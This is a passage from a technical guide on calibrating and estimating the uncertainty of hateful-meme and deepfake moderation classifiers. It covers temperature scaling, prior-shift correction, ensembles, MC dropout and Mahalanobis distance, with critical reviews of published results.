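
With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how posts rank by confidence. A post with logits of 2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.79, and one with logits of 1.2, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.77. At a temperature of 2, these fall to 0.58 and 0.64, so the second post ranks higher. Platt scaling can reorder posts even with two classes, as the two predictions that started at 0.98 show.

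Calibration matters when someone uses the confidence score itself, as in Chow's rule. Calibrated scores also let an operator estimate the number of errors without labels. For example, 9,500 automatic decisions with an average confidence of 0.945 should contain about 520 errors.

### CLIP's own temperature

CLIP already has a temperature, since it multiplies every similarity by $\gamma$ before the softmax. Radford and colleagues let training adjust this multiplier from a starting value of about 14, but capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. It ended at the cap in every CLIP model that *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) examined. Its value therefore depends on this cap as well as on the training task of picking the right caption out of a batch of 32,768.

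For photos, the temperature correction is small and carries over well to new collections. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) fitted one temperature per model on ImageNet and reused it with other photo collections and other descriptions. The best values were around 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another. At 1.55, the similarities of 0.26 and 0.25 from the first section give the closer match a probability of 66% instead of 73%. For one common CLIP version, the reused temperature lowered average ECE on three collections from 6.3% to 2.2%. Fitting a temperature on labels from each collection instead lowered it to 0.9%.

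Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, extended the test to 35 models. Before scaling, some were worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. After scaling, their average ECE was 5%, against 15% for the ImageNet classifiers, whose calibration had got worse. A temperature fitted on images with different classes still worked, and 40 to 50 labelled images were about as good as a full calibration set. Labelling 50 memes is practical for an operator. However, these studies didn't test whether a temperature fitted on photos of animals would work for hateful memes, and it may not, because recognising an insult is a different task from recognising an object.

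### What prompt tuning and fine-tuning do

Prompt tuning adapts CLIP without changing its encoders. Developers replace the words around a class name, such as "a photo of a", with a few trainable vectors, and fit these on perhaps 16 labelled images per class. Researchers then test the model on the classes it trained on and on new ones, changing only the class name in the prompt.

In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) did this on 11 photo collections. CoOp is the basic prompt-tuning method, MaPLe also adds trainable vectors to the image encoder, and KgCoOp keeps the tuned descriptions close to handwritten ones.

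| Average ECE (%) | Trained classes | With temperature scaling | New classes | With temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 3.6 | – | 4.4 | – |
| CoOp | 6.4 | 3.0 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| MaPLe | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| KgCoOp | 6.0 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 5.2 |

Temperature scaling improved CoOp's calibration on both trained and new classes, but worsened MaPLe's on new classes and KgCoOp's on both. Some of these differences may be noise, because the results with and without scaling apparently come from separate training runs. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, yet CoOp's accuracy on trained classes is 81.0% without it and 83.1% with it.

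After tuning, CLIP is usually underconfident on trained classes and overconfident on new ones, so one temperature can't correct both. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern using the angles between text vectors. If the vectors of two classes are at an angle $\theta$, the margin between their logits is at most $2\gamma\sin(\theta/2)$. With $\gamma = 100$ and an angle of 1 degree, that limit is 1.75, so a two-class model can't be more than about 85% confident about any image. Tuning can push the vectors of trained classes together, which lowers this limit. It also moves text vectors away from where CLIP's original training put them, which can inflate the margins for new classes.

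Ahamed and colleagues add two penalties to training, one for class vectors that crowd together and one for vectors that drift from their original positions. This reduced ECE on new classes from 6.0% to 3.9% on average across nine tuning methods, and from 12.6% to 4.8% for CoOp. Using only the first penalty made MaPLe's calibration on new classes worse.

A moderation system gets a new class when its operator adds a policy category. With a new meme format, the classes stay the same and the images change. Ahamed and colleagues also tested changes in images, using altered versions of ImageNet, and MaPLe's ECE was about 3%, lower than untuned CLIP's 4%. The evidence against prompt tuning is mostly about new categories.

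Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompt vectors separately for each incoming image, without labels. *A-TPT* (2025) reports that this raises average accuracy from 61% to 64% but also raises ECE from 7.0% to 12.1%. C-TPT, an existing remedy, brings ECE back down to 7.4% and keeps the accuracy.

Evidence on how fine-tuning the encoders affects calibration is mixed. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found that untuned models were better calibrated than fine-tuned ones of similar accuracy, once both had a fitted temperature. But in federated learning, where many devices train a model without pooling their data, *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) found that updating the encoders gave better calibration than prompt tuning. A developer should fit a new temperature after any tuning.

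### Correcting for the share of hateful posts

Developers often train and calibrate models on data with a much higher share of hateful posts than the platform receives. If half of the training and calibration posts are hateful but only 2% of live posts are, and the model gives a live post a 0.90 probability of being hateful, that estimate is far too high.

The correction works on odds, the probability of "hateful" divided by the probability of "harmless". With $\pi$ for the share of hateful posts in the old data and $\pi'$ for the live share,

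$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

The old odds are 0.90/0.10 = 9. The old share has odds of 1, and the live share has odds of 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio of the live share's odds to the old share's odds gives new odds of 9/49 = 0.18, or a probability of about 0.16.

Counting posts gives the same answer. If a classifier is calibrated on equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, a score of 0.90 is nine times as common among the hateful ones. Suppose 9% of hateful posts and 1% of harmless posts get this score. If 200 of 10,000 live posts are hateful, 18 of them get the score, as do 98 of the 9,800 harmless posts. So 18 of the 116 posts with this score are hateful, or about 16%.

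Unlike a temperature, this correction changes the predictions and which posts go to human review. The post is now "harmless" with a confidence of 0.84, while a post that started with a hateful probability of 0.10 is now "harmless" with a confidence of 0.998. Both had a confidence of 0.90 before the correction. The most uncertain posts are now those that started with a hateful probability of 0.98, and they should go to review first.

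The correction assumes that the old probabilities were calibrated for the old data and that only the class proportions differ. Within each class, hateful or harmless, live posts must resemble training posts. Curated datasets often break this assumption. For example, many harmless posts in Hateful Memes are confounders, which are much harder to classify than the holiday photos common on a real platform.

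The way examples are selected can also make a calibration set unrepresentative of live posts, and this is less visible. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) kept only the comments in a text dataset that had at least ten annotators, which raised the toxic share from 8% to 39%. Those comments probably differ from the rest in other ways too, so adjusting the toxic share alone wouldn't correct for the selection. A calibration set drawn at random from live posts needs no correction, though it may contain few hateful examples.

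### Safety-Flag

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured calibration in moderation directly, though only for text. The benchmark combines about 200 items from each of seven existing safety datasets, half harmful and half harmless. Six general-purpose language models and four guard models, which are trained specifically for moderation, flagged each item or let it pass. Hu took the general models' confidence from the probabilities of the two permitted answers, fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, and measured ECE on the other half. The table shows averages over 20 random splits.

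| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

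All six models were overconfident, and temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperatures were much higher than those for CLIP. A temperature of 9.0 lowers a confidence of 0.98 to 0.61.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model catches harmful items. OLMo ties for the lowest ECE before scaling but misses more than half of them. Llama has the opposite problem and flags almost everything. When Hu computed ECE separately for each class, Llama's was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, while OLMo's was 31% and 6%. This split is best read as a measure of whether a model leans toward labeling items harmful or harmless, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high ECE within one class. For example, if 2% of posts are hateful, a model that gives every post a 2% chance of being hateful is calibrated overall but wrong about all the hateful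 ones.

Temperature scaling did not change which way the models leaned or how they ranked items by confidence. With or without scaling, if humans reviewed the least confident half of the items, the error rate on the rest would be 8% for Gemma, down from 17%, but 25% for OLMo, down from 32%.

On six of the datasets, the guard models were better calibrated than the general models and raised fewer false alarms. Their ECE ranged from 8% to 18%, against an average of 21% for the general models. Two of them, WildGuard and Aegis, were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmark. Of the other two, Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50%. The general models missed 18% on average.

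Half of the benchmark items are harmful, so the fitted temperatures suit a stream with the same share of harmful posts. The ranking of models also depends on this share. Gemma is right on 83% of the benchmark items and OLMo on 68%. If only 2% of posts were harmful and the models' error rates within each class stayed the same, Gemma would be right on 73% of posts and OLMo on 89%.

### When the data shift

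A fitted temperature is reliable only to the extent that the calibration posts resemble the live ones. Guo and colleagues assume that both come from the same source. When Tu and colleagues used different sources for calibration and testing, scaling left the ImageNet classifiers worse calibrated than before, while the vision-language models stayed well calibrated. This is encouraging for new image styles, but a new meme format can also change what the words mean.

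Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the content. On a dataset of moral judgments, OLMo missed 80% of the harmful items in Safety-Flag. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "pass", the model missed only 2% of the harmful items but flagged 73% of the harmless ones. A temperature fitted with one version of such a prompt therefore can't be trusted for another version.

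Even recalibrating on a mixture of old and new posts may not help much. Suppose all posts have a logit margin of 4, and the model is right on 88% of posts in familiar formats and 60% of those in new ones. A temperature of 2, fitted on familiar posts, gives every post a confidence of 0.88. If a tenth of the posts now have new formats, overall accuracy is 85%, and refitting raises the temperature to 2.3 and lowers every confidence to 0.85. ECE on the mixture is then zero, but the model is underconfident by 3 points on familiar posts and overconfident by 25 points on new ones.

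## Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Temperature scaling gives a familiar post and a new one the same confidence if their margins are equal, so a deferral system needs a second signal to tell them apart. One option is to run each post through several versions of the classifier and measure how much their answers differ. The versions should agree on familiar posts, where the training data determine the answer, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the answer depends more on chance differences in training.

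### The two procedures

A deep ensemble is a group of classifiers trained separately for the same task.

1. Train K copies of the classifier on the same data, each with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. A common choice is K = 5.
2. Run each post through all K members and record $p_k$, the probability of "hateful" from member $k$.
3. Average the probabilities and use the average as the prediction.
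4. Compute the variance of the K probabilities as a measure of disagreement.

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout creates multiple versions of a single trained model. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero on each training pass, which discourages the network from relying too much on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (2022) explains that Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and argued that the resulting spread in predictions approximates the uncertainty over the weights in a Bayesian model.

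1. Train one classifier with dropout.
2. Leave dropout on and run each post through the model T times, often 20 or 30. Each pass drops different values.
3. Compute the average and the variance as for an ensemble, with T in place of K:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k^2 - \bar p^2.$$

If five passes give 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the average is 0.80 and the variance is 0.005, which is a standard deviation of about 0.07. With 20 passes, the measured standard deviation is typically off by about 16%. The same post can therefore get a different score on a second run unless the operator fixes the random seed.

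An ensemble can also average logits instead of probabilities, which gives more weight to very confident members. If two members give probabilities of 0.999 and 0.20, the average probability is 0.60, but averaging their logits gives 0.94. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, compared the two methods on ensembles whose members see different inputs, such as sound and video. Averaging logits was more accurate on clips of actors expressing emotions, at every ensemble size from two to eight. Its effect on calibration varied. With two members, it gave a lower ECE than averaging probabilities on one version of ImageNet (3% against 22%), but a higher one on the emotion clips when the video model had trained on only a third of the data (26% against 13%).

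### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. In bits, it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for an even split between two classes. The entropy of the averaged prediction, $H(\bar p)$, is called predictive entropy. Because $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_k$,

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sum_y p_k(y)\log_2 \bar p(y).$$

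Writing $\log_2 \bar p(y)$ as $\log_2 p_k(y) - \log_2 \frac{p_k(y)}{\bar p(y)}$ splits this into two terms:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{mean member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sum_y p_k(y)\log_2\frac{p_k(y)}{\bar p(y)}}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

The first term is how unsure the members are individually. The second is the average distance of each member's prediction from the group's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all members give the same probabilities. It is called "mutual information" because it is how much someone would learn about the predicted label by finding out which member produced it. The split works only if the ensemble averages probabilities rather than logits.

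| Members' probabilities of "hateful" | Average | Predictive entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.98, 0.03, 0.97, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.33 bits | 0.67 bits |

In the second row, the members at 0.02 and 0.98 each have an entropy of 0.14 bits, those at 0.03 and 0.97 each have 0.19 bits, and the last has 1 bit. The mean of these is 0.33 bits, so the remaining 0.67 bits of the ensemble's 1-bit total entropy come from disagreement between members.

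Researchers usually interpret mean member entropy as data uncertainty and mutual information as model uncertainty, which would make the first post ambiguous and the second unfamiliar. This interpretation can be wrong, because all five members can also output 0.50 when none of them has learned anything about a new symbol.

Mutual information works poorly as the only score for escalation. It would put the first post at the back of the queue, although the model has an even chance of being wrong about it. Predictive entropy would put both posts at the front. But with two classes, predictive entropy ranks posts exactly as the averaged confidence does, so an operator who wants to catch errors can use the averaged confidence instead. Mutual information is more useful for deciding what to do next, for example which posts to label and add to the training data.

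Disagreement among ensemble members may not be a good sign of unfamiliar inputs either. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that it was not for image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Ensembles still detected unfamiliar images better than single models did. The paper attributes this to averaging, which cancels some of the different mistakes that members make about which images are unfamiliar.

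### Cheaper versions for large models

An ensemble of five 7-billion-parameter models takes up about 70 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and each model needs its own training run. Developers can avoid most of this storage and training by sharing parts of the model between ensemble members. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes several of the options below for text models that score answers.

| Method | Training | Memory | Computation per post |
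|---|---|---|---|
| K separate models | K full runs | K models | K passes |
| Dropout throughout the model | One run | One model | T passes |
| Dropout just before the head | One run | One model | One encoder pass, T passes through the head |
| K heads on a frozen encoder | K short runs | One encoder and K small heads | One encoder pass |
| K adapters on a frozen model | K light runs | One model and K small adapters | K passes |
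| K prompts | None | One model | One encoder pass for CLIP, K passes for a generative model |

An adapter is a small trainable addition to a frozen model. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) writes member $m$ as

$$W_m = W_0 + B_m A_m,$$

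where $W_0$ is the shared matrix and $B_m$ and $A_m$ belong to that member. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Five such adapters on two matrices in each of 32 layers take up about 42 MB, compared with 56 GB for four more copies of the model.

Adapters save memory but not computation, because each one changes what happens inside the model and so needs its own pass. On the platform from the running example, five adapters would mean 50,000 passes a day, and MC dropout with 20 passes would mean 200,000. Running passes in parallel keeps the delay short but doesn't reduce the total computation. An operator could make the extra passes only for the 2,000 posts with the lowest confidence, for 50,000 passes in all, but would learn nothing more about the confident errors that are hardest to find.

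*FoMo X* (2026) describes another shortcut, for a model that detects outliers. Its developers run the dropout passes in advance and train a small extra head to predict the standard deviation of their outputs from a single pass. The head may predict poorly on inputs unlike its training data, where the estimate matters most.

For a model used without training, combining several prompts is the option that takes the least compute. With CLIP, a developer can write five descriptions of a hateful meme, encode each one once, and compare every image with all five. Disagreement between the results reflects sensitivity to wording, which can be useful to know given how much a small change to the prompt mattered in Hu's test. But every prompt uses the same weights, so a gap in what the model learned affects all the answers. Sampling several answers to the same prompt has the same limitation.

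### Members that share an encoder

Heads on a frozen encoder have a similar problem. Suppose CLIP's image encoder maps a new hate symbol to nearly the same vector as a harmless logo. All five heads receive that vector and classify the post as harmless with high confidence. Heads can give different predictions for the same vector, but none can recover information that the encoder has dropped.

How developers vary the heads matters too. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) trained groups of linear heads on a frozen CLIP encoder to classify photos, varying either the starting weights, the order of the training data or each head's subset of the data. It used how often pairs of heads agreed to estimate accuracy on shifted photos without labels, which works only if agreement falls as accuracy falls. Agreement did fall when the heads had different starting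 weights, but heads trained on different orders or subsets still agreed too often on the shifted photos. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the accuracy estimates were off by 15% on average with different starting weights, 37% with different orders and 36% with different subsets.

Even different starting weights may not help if training is too long. The usual training loss for a linear head has no separate local minima, so long training generally leads every head to nearly the same solution. The experiment also measured accuracy over whole collections of photos, and a group of heads that gets the average right may still rank individual posts badly.

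Developers can make adapters more varied by changing the training settings as well as the random seed. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), five adapters for a text model differ only in their random seed. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) gives its five adapters different ranks, learning rates and target layers, and trains each on its own random resample of the data. Disagreement among these adapters then reflects training choices that the data don't determine. *ST-LoRA* (2026), which applies adapter ensembles to farm images, notes that there is little research on how these settings affect the results.

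Another solution is to use ensemble members with different encoders. *COOkeD* (2025) averages the class probabilities of an ordinary image classifier, zero-shot CLIP and a trained head on CLIP. Because it combines only the final probabilities, it can use a small network with a large one.

### Encoders without dropout

MC dropout needs dropout layers, which CLIP models generally lack (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2025, *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*). If a developer switches on MC dropout in a model without these layers, all T passes are identical and the variance is zero for every post, which looks like perfect certainty.

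One remedy is to add dropout to the encoder and fine-tune the model with it. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) uses a dropout rate of 0.1 inside a pretrained image encoder, adds another dropout layer before the head, and makes 30 passes per medical image. It takes the prediction from one extra pass without dropout, so the random passes affect only the uncertainty estimate. *UAT-LITE* (2026), which works with text, uses dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.3 in different parts of the network.

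Too much dropout can make a detector useless. In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) tested a face-only deepfake detector at several dropout rates. Its accuracy on one dataset's faces fell from 98% at a rate of 0.2 to 50% at 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The average variance only doubled, from 0.015 to 0.030, so an operator watching the variance alone would not have realised that the detector had stopped working.

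Adding dropout only before a linear head is easy and cheap, but on CLIP's vectors it measures very little. If the dropout rate is $r$, the head's weights are $w_i$ and the post's vector is $v$, the variance of the logit is

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i w_i^2 v_i^2.$$

This formula doesn't depend on how close the post is to the training data. CLIP's vectors all have length 1, so if the weights are of similar size, the variance is about the same for every post. The variance of the probabilities will still differ between posts, mainly because the softmax curve is steep near 0.5 and flat near 0 and 1, but the original confidence score already contains that information.

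Gomes and colleagues vary the input instead. To judge how well a caption describes an image, they hide random patches of the image and random content words of the caption, such as nouns and verbs, and compute CLIP's similarity for every pair of masked image and masked caption. Ten masked images and ten masked captions give 100 scores but need only ten passes through each encoder. The spread of these scores would be harder to interpret for memes. Hiding a slur can make a hateful meme harmless, so a wide spread may only mean that the meme depends on one word.

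### What is known about memes

No one appears to have published a test of whether ensembles or MC dropout can identify a model's errors on hateful memes. The closest work is on text. *Prediction Uncertainty Estimation for Hate Speech Classification* (2019) and *To BAN or not to BAN* (2020) applied MC dropout to hate speech, and Kivlichan and colleagues tested ensembles on online comments.

Burenko and Vetrov tested separate image and text models on Hateful Memes but measured only accuracy. The image model was right on 51.4% of memes and the text model on 71.3%. A network trained on both inputs together reached 72.4% and beat ensembles of the separate models, although ensembles won on most of their other datasets. The dataset's benign confounders may explain this, since they give a single-input model little to learn from.

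The joint network may not have combined the two inputs much either. Its text encoder alone classified 72.2% of memes correctly, and Burenko and Vetrov suggest that the image encoder may only have helped the text encoder train better. A developer who wants an ensemble for memes should therefore start with members that each read both image and text, and check that they do better than a text-only model.

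### Political deepfakes

The most direct comparison of the two methods for moderation, in Gardoș's *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), uses images without captions. Gardoș selected 4,000 images from a larger collection by searching their descriptions for words such as "election" and politicians' names. Half were real and half AI-generated. Gardoș trained two standard image networks, EfficientNet-B4 and the smaller ResNet-18, on 2,800 images, and used 600 for validation and 600 for testing. The split was random, so the same politicians and generators appear in both the training and test images. A separate test used fakes from generators absent from the training data.

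The table compares an ordinary single pass, temperature scaling, one pass with dropout on, the average of 20 such passes, and an ensemble of five networks.

| | Accuracy, familiar generators | ECE | NLL | Accuracy, held-out generators | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EfficientNet-B4** | | | | | | |
| Single pass | 97.0% | 6.7% | 0.075 | 90.0% | 10.8% | 0.245 |
| Temperature scaling | 97.0% | 14.8% | 0.166 | 90.0% | 5.5% | 0.190 |
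| One dropout pass | 98.7% | 5.5% | 0.078 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.230 |
| 20 dropout passes | 96.5% | 7.2% | 0.082 | 89.5% | 6.2% | 0.195 |
| Ensemble of five | 98.5% | 6.4% | 0.080 | 91.0% | 5.8% | 0.185 |
| **ResNet-18** | | | | | | |
| Single pass | 93.0% | 13.8% | 0.181 | 86.0% | 14.5% | 0.320 |
| Temperature scaling | 93.0% | 25.5% | 0.320 | 86.0% | 8.0% | 0.260 |
| One dropout pass | 95.3% | 9.0% | 0.192 | 87.0% | 12.5% | 0.305 |
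| 20 dropout passes | 92.7% | 13.9% | 0.185 | 85.5% | 8.2% | 0.265 |
| Ensemble of five | 94.7% | 11.5% | 0.194 | 87.5% | 7.8% | 0.250 |

Neither ensembling nor Monte Carlo dropout clearly helped on familiar generators. The EfficientNet ensemble made 9 errors and the single network made 18, but Gardoș's confidence intervals for their accuracies overlap. Averaging twenty dropout passes gave no better calibration than an ordinary pass and lower accuracy than a single dropout pass, although averaging usually helps.

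The temperature scaling results suggest a mistake. Gardoș fitted the temperature by minimising NLL on validation images from the same source, so NLL on the test images should have fallen or stayed about the same. Instead it more than doubled for EfficientNet. EfficientNet is right 97% of the time, so it can be overconfident by 3 points at most, and most of its 6.7% ECE must come from underconfidence. A temperature below 1 would correct this, but the fitted one seems to have lowered confidence even further.

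All the methods reduced ECE on images from held-out generators. Temperature scaling did about as well as the ensemble, with a fifth of the computation. This may be partly luck, since a temperature too high for familiar images can happen to suit unfamiliar ones on which the network is overconfident. The ensemble separated real images from fakes slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.952 against 0.942 for EfficientNet and 0.920 against 0.905 for ResNet. Gardoș reports both differences as statistically significant but doesn't give the size of the held-out set. The reported accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit 200 images. With that many, the margin of error on each accuracy would be about 4 points, more than any of the differences between methods.

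Gardoș reports how well each uncertainty score separated wrong predictions from right ones on familiar generators. For EfficientNet, the AUROC was 1.000 with entropy over 20 dropout passes, 1.000 with their variance and 0.989 with the ensemble's variance. For ResNet, the figures were 0.992, 0.997 and 0.884. Gardoș does not report the AUROC for ordinary confidence from a single pass, so it is unclear what the extra passes added. The paper also gives no AUROC for held-out generators, where it would be most useful.

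Gardoș also examined whether variance helps predict errors once the confidence is known. The analysis groups predictions into four bands by their average probability over 20 passes, from 0.55–0.65 up to 0.85–0.95, and compares error rates between the high-variance and low-variance halves of each band. In the lower three bands, the error rate was only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points higher in the high-variance half, which could be chance. In the top band, it was 3.0 points higher for EfficientNet (95% interval 1.4 to 4.6) and 2.5 points higher for ResNet (1.0 to 4.0). Gardoș concludes that variance is useful as a second check on confident predictions. If so, an operator would need to run the extra passes on posts with confident predictions, which a system designed to save compute would skip.

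However, the intervals are too narrow for a test of this size. Even if all 600 images fell in EfficientNet's top band and the low-variance half contained no errors, a 3-point difference would have a margin of error of 1.9 points, but Gardoș reports 1.6. The real band must hold far fewer images, because most predictions are close to 0 or 1.

The bands also conflict with EfficientNet's perfect error ranking. If every wrong prediction is less certain than every right one, and some errors lie in the top band, every prediction in the lower bands must be wrong. Both halves of each lower band would then have the same error rate, but Gardoș reports small differences between them.

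The source of the variance is also unclear. Gardoș describes keeping the dropout layers of the original networks, but the standard ResNet-18 has none. Predictions also varied slightly at a dropout rate of zero, when all passes should have been identical. Another random component may have been active, such as batch normalisation left in training mode, which makes an image's score depend on the other images processed with it. Using variance to check confident predictions is worth testing, but these numbers are weak evidence that it works.

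### Deepfakes from unseen generators

Kose and colleagues studied uncertainty across generators in more depth, using face videos. They trained detectors on real videos and four kinds of fake, then tested them on a fifth kind. Their main method is a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range for each weight and draws new weights on every pass. The split into mean member entropy and mutual information works as it does for an ensemble.

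The table gives results for two detectors. ResNet-18 looks at the images directly, while FakeCatcher looks for traces of blood flow in the skin. Because the test contains only fakes, accuracy is the share of them that each detector identified.

| Held-out kind of fake | ResNet-18: caught | ResNet-18: mutual information | FakeCatcher: caught | FakeCatcher: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
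| Deepfakes | 98% | 0.036 | 96% | 0.003 |
| Face2Face | 91% | 0.139 | 70% | 0.015 |
| NeuralTextures | 71% | 0.151 | 68% | 0.013 |
| FaceShifter | 47% | 0.142 | 72% | 0.008 |
| FaceSwap | 18% | 0.090 | 83% | 0.007 |

ResNet-18 missed 82% of the FaceSwap videos and only 9% of the Face2Face videos, yet its mutual information was lower on FaceSwap. A deferral rule based on mutual information would tend to send reviewers the Face2Face videos, which the detector mostly got right, and leave the FaceSwap errors unreviewed. FakeCatcher's mutual information tracked its accuracy much better, though not perfectly.

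Kose and colleagues conclude that uncertainty correlates strongly with performance on unseen generators, but the ResNet-18 results don't support that. The sampled versions of a network can all miss the same fakes, for instance because none has learned the relevant traces, and so agree on the wrong answer. Before relying on disagreement between them, an operator should test it on several held-out generators and look at the worst result as well as the average.

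The Bayesian versions could also be less accurate. When EfficientNet was trained and tested on all five kinds of fake, converting it to a Bayesian version reduced its accuracy from 99.4% to 90.9%. None of the fakes came from diffusion models.

### Disagreement between kinds of evidence

Ensemble members trained on the same inputs may make the same mistakes, so another approach gives each member different evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (Farooq, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCERN, a deepfake detector with three branches. The first uses CLIP's image encoder. The second checks whether facial features fit together, such as whether a smile matches the muscles around the mouth. The third examines how those features and low-level traces, such as noise and blending at the edge of the face, depend on each other in real and fake images.

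DISCERN measures the disagreement between two branches as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their probabilities for the two classes, and then averages this over the three pairs of branches. If two branches give "fake" a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.1, the disagreement is 0 for one pair and 0.78 for each of the other two, for an average of 0.52.

Each of the detector's branches produces a non-negative amount of evidence for "real" and for "fake", and DISCERN adds these up with learned weights. With two classes and total evidence $E$, the uncertainty score is $u = 2/(E+2)$, so it is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when $E = 18$. During training, an extra penalty pulls $u$ towards the measured disagreement. Once trained, DISCERN needs only one pass per image.

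Farooq and colleagues trained DISCERN on one deepfake dataset and tested it on five others. It had the lowest ECE of six detectors on four of the five. On the second version of Celeb-DF, its ECE was 1.4%, and the next best was 2.9%. It also ranked its errors best on all five datasets. When the detectors could abstain on 10% of Celeb-DF videos, DISCERN's AUROC for telling real from fake rose from 0.957 to 0.979, while the AUROC of a CLIP-based detector that used ordinary confidence rose from 0.951 to 0.958.

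These results are good, but it is less clear that disagreement produced them. The main comparison includes neither an ensemble nor MC dropout. Farooq and colleagues report that removing the disagreement penalty from the full system almost quadrupled its ECE. But in their step-by-step comparison, they also credit the penalty with reducing ECE from 6.4% to 5.1% when only the CLIP branch was active and had no second branch to disagree with.

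A meme detector built this way, with one branch for the picture and one for the caption, would fail on the skunk meme because both branches would predict "benign" and the uncertainty would be low. The system would need a third branch that processes the picture and caption together, and the useful signal would be the difference between that branch's prediction and the other two.

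## Scoring how far an input lies from the training data

Ensemble members can agree on an unfamiliar post and all be wrong, as happened with the FaceSwap videos that ResNet-18 missed. Density-based scores measure how closely a post resembles the training data, without using the classifier's prediction. The developer runs the training posts through an encoder, describes where the resulting vectors, called embeddings, lie, and scores each new post by how far its embedding is from them.

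### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, relative to how widely the group spreads in that direction. Li and colleagues, who criticise most such scores, describe the common version, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018:

1. Run the training posts through the encoder and keep their embeddings.
2. Compute the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, such as hateful or harmless.
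3. Subtract the class mean from each embedding and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the results. It records how much the embeddings vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.
4. For a new post with embedding $v$, compute the squared distance to each class mean and keep the smallest:

$$D(v) = \min_c\, (v-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu_c).$$

Suppose the embeddings have two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the class mean is (0, 0). The point (3, 0) scores 3²/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) scores 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The second point scores higher because it is 3 standard deviations from the mean and the first is only 1.5, even though the first is twice as far away in plain distance.

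The covariance of real embeddings is harder to estimate. For vectors of 512 numbers, the covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries. With 512 or fewer training posts, the matrix has no inverse. With a few thousand, the estimates of the smallest variances are still poor, and the formula divides by them. Developers often add a small constant to every variance to reduce the effect of these errors.

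A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the input's distance to the mean of the whole training set, regardless of class. This gives less weight to directions in which all the data vary in similar ways.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

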